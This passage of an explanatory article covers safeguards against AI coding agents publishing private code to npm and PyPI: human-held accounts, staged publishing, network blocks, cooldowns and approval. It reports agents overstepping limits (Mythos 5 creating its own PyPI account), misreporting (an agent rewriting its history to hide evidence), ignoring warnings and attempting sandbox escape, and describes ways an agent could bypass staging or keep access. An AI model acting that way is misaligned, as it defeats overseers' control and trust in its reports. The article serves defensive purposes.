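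The company would be worse off if the agent had put the private code into a new version of an established package. If other packages depend on that package, the owner can't unpublish the new version, even five minutes after publishing it, and the company has to ask npm to remove it.

### Why a person has to hold the account

The engineer can't remove anything without logging in. Mythos 5 registered its own PyPI account with its own email address. If an agent did that and kept the password only on a temporary machine, an engineer who halted it by deleting the machine would delete the password too. The package would then stay online until the company convinced the registry's staff that it had a right to remove a package that appeared to belong to someone else.

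The company can avoid this if an employee owns the account, keeps the password and second login factor, and gives the agent only a token. The employee can then stop the agent by revoking the token, and afterwards log in to remove the releases.

The company also needs a record of each upload, stored where the agent can't change it, because the agent's own report may be wrong or deliberately misleading. In AISI's test, for example, the agent rewrote its history to hide evidence. The record should list the registry, account, package name, version, time and hash. The employee should save a copy of each release before removing it, because npm can't undo an unpublish and the company will need the copy to see which passwords to replace.

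Halting the agent doesn't stop automation that it set up, such as a GitHub workflow that publishes after every change. Smith (2026), in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*, reports that a workflow's permission to publish to npm now expires if the workflow doesn't complete a release within 48 hours. An unused permission would therefore have expired by hour 80, but one that the agent had used successfully would not.

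### Approval before a release becomes public

npm's staged publishing, which holds an archive in a queue until a maintainer approves it, comes closest to making an agent's mistake recoverable. The agent runs `npm stage publish` instead of `npm publish`, and the maintainer can download and inspect the archive before deciding. According to InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026), staging works with any type of token and doesn't require a second login factor. An agent can therefore prepare releases overnight without being able to make them public.

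With staging, the company's private code would stay out of public view whether the engineer halted the agent at minute 5 or hour 80, as long as nobody had approved the package. But when someone stages a package that doesn't exist yet, npm publishes a placeholder under its name, so a name that mentions a secret customer or product would still leak.

Staging protects the company only if the agent can't bypass it. An agent with an ordinary publishing token can release directly with `npm publish`, and one that can read the maintainer's login codes can approve its own staged release. GitHub lets projects restrict an automated build to staging, so that npm rejects any direct release from it. It also recommends that a maintainer approve releases from a trusted device.

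npm is also restricting the tokens that automated systems use to publish without a second factor. From January 2027, these tokens will only be able to read private packages and stage releases, according to The Hacker News' *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (2026). An earlier change, planned for August 2026, stops them from creating other tokens, changing the account's email address or adding maintainers. An agent could otherwise use those powers to keep its access after someone revoked its original token.

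Without such a queue, a project on PyPI has to put the check in its own release process. For example, its build service can wait for a person's approval before running the upload step.

Coding agents that ask permission before running commands offer another check, but users often grant broad permissions to avoid repeated questions. If a user lets an agent run every npm command so it can install packages and run tests, that permission also covers `npm publish`.

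### Trusted publishing proves origin, not intent

Trusted publishing uses short-lived credentials, so an agent has no permanent token to find or leave in a public file. The registry can also record which workflow produced a release, but not whether anyone wanted it. In the keyv attack, for example, the record was accurate but the release was malicious. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

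Projects on npm can also refuse all uploads that use a token. Santos-Grueiro tested the likely effect on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The setting would have stopped all 20 releases by attackers who had only a token, but none of the 21 by attackers who had taken over a maintainer's account. Similarly, a project can restrict an agent that has only a token, but an agent that controls the account can change the restrictions.

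### Private registries and blocked connections

A company can let an agent publish freely to a private registry, where copies normally stay on the company's own machines. PyPI's test registry is public, so it suits an agent rehearsing uploads with harmless code, but not one that works with private code. npm refuses to publish a package whose configuration file marks it as private. This prevents accidental publishing, but an agent that can edit the file can remove the mark.

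Network rules are harder for an agent to bypass. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic told its outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The test environment may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside it.

A coding agent usually needs the internet to install packages, so blocking all access would stop it from working. Blocking only uploads is easy on PyPI, which uses a separate address for them. npm uses the same address for uploads and downloads, so a firewall that only checks addresses can't tell them apart. A caching proxy that accepts download requests and rejects everything else works for both registries. But the agent may still be able to push changes to a GitHub repository whose workflow publishes automatically, so the company has to restrict those pushes too.

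Anthropic has also added a program that monitors its evaluations for attempts to escape the test environment. When the program detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A company could check upload commands in the same way.

Instructions are a weaker safeguard. Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second wording can be false, as it was for Mythos 5. But an agent may still disobey an accurate instruction, and Mythos 5 often ignored accurate warnings in AISI's tests.

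### Cooldowns before installation

If an agent publishes harmful code, other people can protect themselves by waiting before they install it. Waiting doesn't help the company in the example, because anyone can download its private code in the meantime.

Cooldowns began as protection against deleted packages. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that the update bot Renovate added one in 2019 because npm authors could unpublish a release within 72 hours. If a project adopted a release immediately and the author then withdrew it, the project's builds could break.

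Most newer cooldowns are meant to keep out malware. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) compares cooldown settings across tools. npm, pip and uv offer a cooldown, but users have to turn it on. pnpm, another installer for npm packages, has had one on by default since version 11.

| Tool | Default wait | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| npm | None | Optional since February 2026 |
| pnpm | One day | Accepts a newer release if no older one fits, unless the user has set the wait explicitly |
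| pip | None | Accepts a rolling period, such as seven days, since version 26.1 |
| uv | None | Accepts a rolling period since December 2025 |
| Dependabot | Three days | Doesn't apply to security updates |
| Renovate | None | Three days for npm packages in its "best practices" configuration |
| Snyk's update bot | 21 days | Users can't change it |

Few projects used Dependabot's cooldown while it was optional. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 of them, about 9 percent, had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026. The most common cooldown was seven days.

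Setting a cooldown doesn't guarantee that it works. One project in the study had typed `default` instead of `default-days`, so Dependabot didn't delay anything. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Package Manager Trends* that an old version of pnpm ignored the setting altogether, a problem that was discovered after an attack on the development tool Nx. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognise.

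### How much does waiting help?

The benefit of a cooldown depends on how quickly people detect harmful releases:

share of harmful releases still undetected after waiting time c = 1 − F(c)

F(c) is the share of harmful releases that someone detects within time c of publication. If that share is 80 percent after a week, F(7 days) is 0.8, and a seven-day cooldown lets through the other 20 percent.

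In November 2025, William Woodruff, co-author of the withdrawn proposal to limit deletion on PyPI, published an analysis of ten attacks, eight of which had lasted less than a week. *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) quotes his finding that a 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one. The exception was presumably the backdoor in xz, a compression tool, which took about five weeks to discover.

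Santos-Grueiro's 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, give a more favourable result. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, so 1 − F(1 day) is about 12 percent. A seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40, which leaves about 2 percent. Three days would have done equally well, because those 40 were all removed within two and a half days. The other release has no known removal time.

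Counting releases makes a one-day cooldown look slightly better than it is, because one attack can produce many releases. The five releases that would have passed came from two of the 12 attacks, so about 17 percent of the attacks would have passed undetected.

The two analyses also cover different attacks. Santos-Grueiro included only those that used stolen credentials, while Woodruff's ten included the xz backdoor, which its author had prepared for years. Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026) quotes GitHub product manager Carlin Cherry, who warns that cooldowns do little against dormant backdoors, compromised build systems or sabotage by maintainers. GitHub chose a three-day cooldown for Dependabot because a review of 21 well-known attacks found that people usually caught the malicious version within hours.

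Both analyses probably overstate F(c), because they can't include malware that is still undetected, however long it has been online.

### Security fixes and false alarms

A cooldown delays repairs as well as attacks. Dependabot therefore exempts fixes for flaws with a published advisory, and overrides pnpm and Yarn's own cooldowns for these fixes. Renovate and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, can lift the wait in similar circumstances. But a fix without a published advisory has to wait like any other release.

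The exception for security fixes could also help attackers. As insanitybit points out, someone who controls a package could report a flaw in the old version and present the malicious release as the fix. Projects that install security updates without review would then get the malware sooner. An installer could reduce this risk by asking the user to name the exact version, as Cargo's experimental cooldown does, instead of lifting the wait automatically.

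Most of the releases that a cooldown holds back are harmless. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a proxy that makes employees wait seven days for new npm and PyPI releases. It refused 71 downloads in its first 12 days, and all those he checked were ordinary releases. About six refusals a day across a company seem tolerable, unless one of them blocks an urgent fix.

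### What happens if everyone waits?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that a cooldown works because other people install the release first and get hacked, which alerts everyone else. He doesn't think a whole community of programmers can sensibly or morally rely on that.

There is also a practical problem, because if everyone waited, no early users would be left to notice an attack. Suppose automatic scanners find 80 percent of harmful releases within three days, and users who install them independently find 60 percent. Then 8 percent remain undetected:

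(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08

If nobody installs anything during those three days, only the scanners can find malware, and 20 percent remains. These invented numbers show why cooldowns would still help if everyone used them, but less than the published analyses suggest. The loss in effectiveness depends on how many attacks only users would have noticed.

Attackers would also adapt. insanitybit argues that we can't judge from past attacks how well cooldowns would work if most people used them, because those attackers expected victims to update quickly. An attacker who expects a seven-day wait can write code that does nothing suspicious for eight days. Scanning the code might still catch this, but just running the package and observing what it does probably wouldn't.

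Paterson would prefer a single delay at the registry, which would hold every new release in an upload queue, as the Linux distribution Debian does, while scanners examined it. The registry would also notify the package's maintainers, who could stop a release they hadn't authorised. This would protect people who never configure a cooldown or who bypass theirs by accident, for instance by running `pip install` outside the project where they set it.

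A queue would also give a company time to cancel an agent's release, but it wouldn't necessarily keep private code secret. Paterson suggests that the registry show the public what has changed in each queued release and let volunteers test it, which would expose any private code from the start of the wait. To make both kinds of mistake recoverable, the registry would have to show queued files only to the package's maintainers and trusted scanners.

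### Should a person approve every release?

The argument for treating publication as irreversible is that a company can't know whether a stranger will copy a package its agent uploads, or prove afterwards that no one did. Waiting for approval takes some time, but a company can't recover a lost trade secret. On this view, an agent may write, build and test code by itself, but a person should approve any step that makes code public.

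Paterson applies this rule to Soapstones, his public service where AI agents store instructions for one another. Moderators check each upload for attacks. The agent's owner also has to approve it, because a language model might include an API key by mistake.

Critics of such rules say that approvals slow work down and soon become a habit. npm 12 blocks installation scripts until the developer allows them, but the vulnerability researcher Paul McCarty expects many developers to approve them without looking, because they mainly want the build to work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*. Similarly, automated monitors at Anthropic flagged faulty training environments, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

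npm's own approval page makes careless approval easier. A maintainer can select as many as 100 staged packages and approve them all with one login check. If some of the releases fail, npm doesn't reverse the ones that succeeded.

A rough comparison shows when approval is worth the trouble:

chance of a serious mistake × share of mistakes the reviewer catches × loss per mistake > cost of the review

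Suppose a review takes five minutes and costs $5, a leak would cost $50,000, and reviewers catch half of all leaks. Review then pays for itself if more than one release in 5,000 would leak something. If reviewers become careless and catch only one leak in 20, the threshold rises to one in 500. These figures are also invented, and a company can't reliably estimate the loss in advance. But careless reviewing only weakens the case for checking every release and doesn't eliminate it, especially when an agent works with valuable private code.

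A company can keep reviewers attentive by asking them less often, letting the agent publish to a private registry freely and requiring a person's approval only before code becomes public. The reviewer should see the destination, the account, and any files that are new or unusually large. The 59.8 MB source map that exposed Claude Code's source would have stood out in that list.

The case for requiring approval also depends on the project. If an agent maintains an open-source package whose code is already public, a new release will rarely disclose much, and a scan for passwords can catch some of what it would. A harmful release could still reach every dependent, so a package used by thousands of projects needs a careful reviewer more than an unused package does. If the reviewer misses a password and approves the release, the company still has to replace the password.
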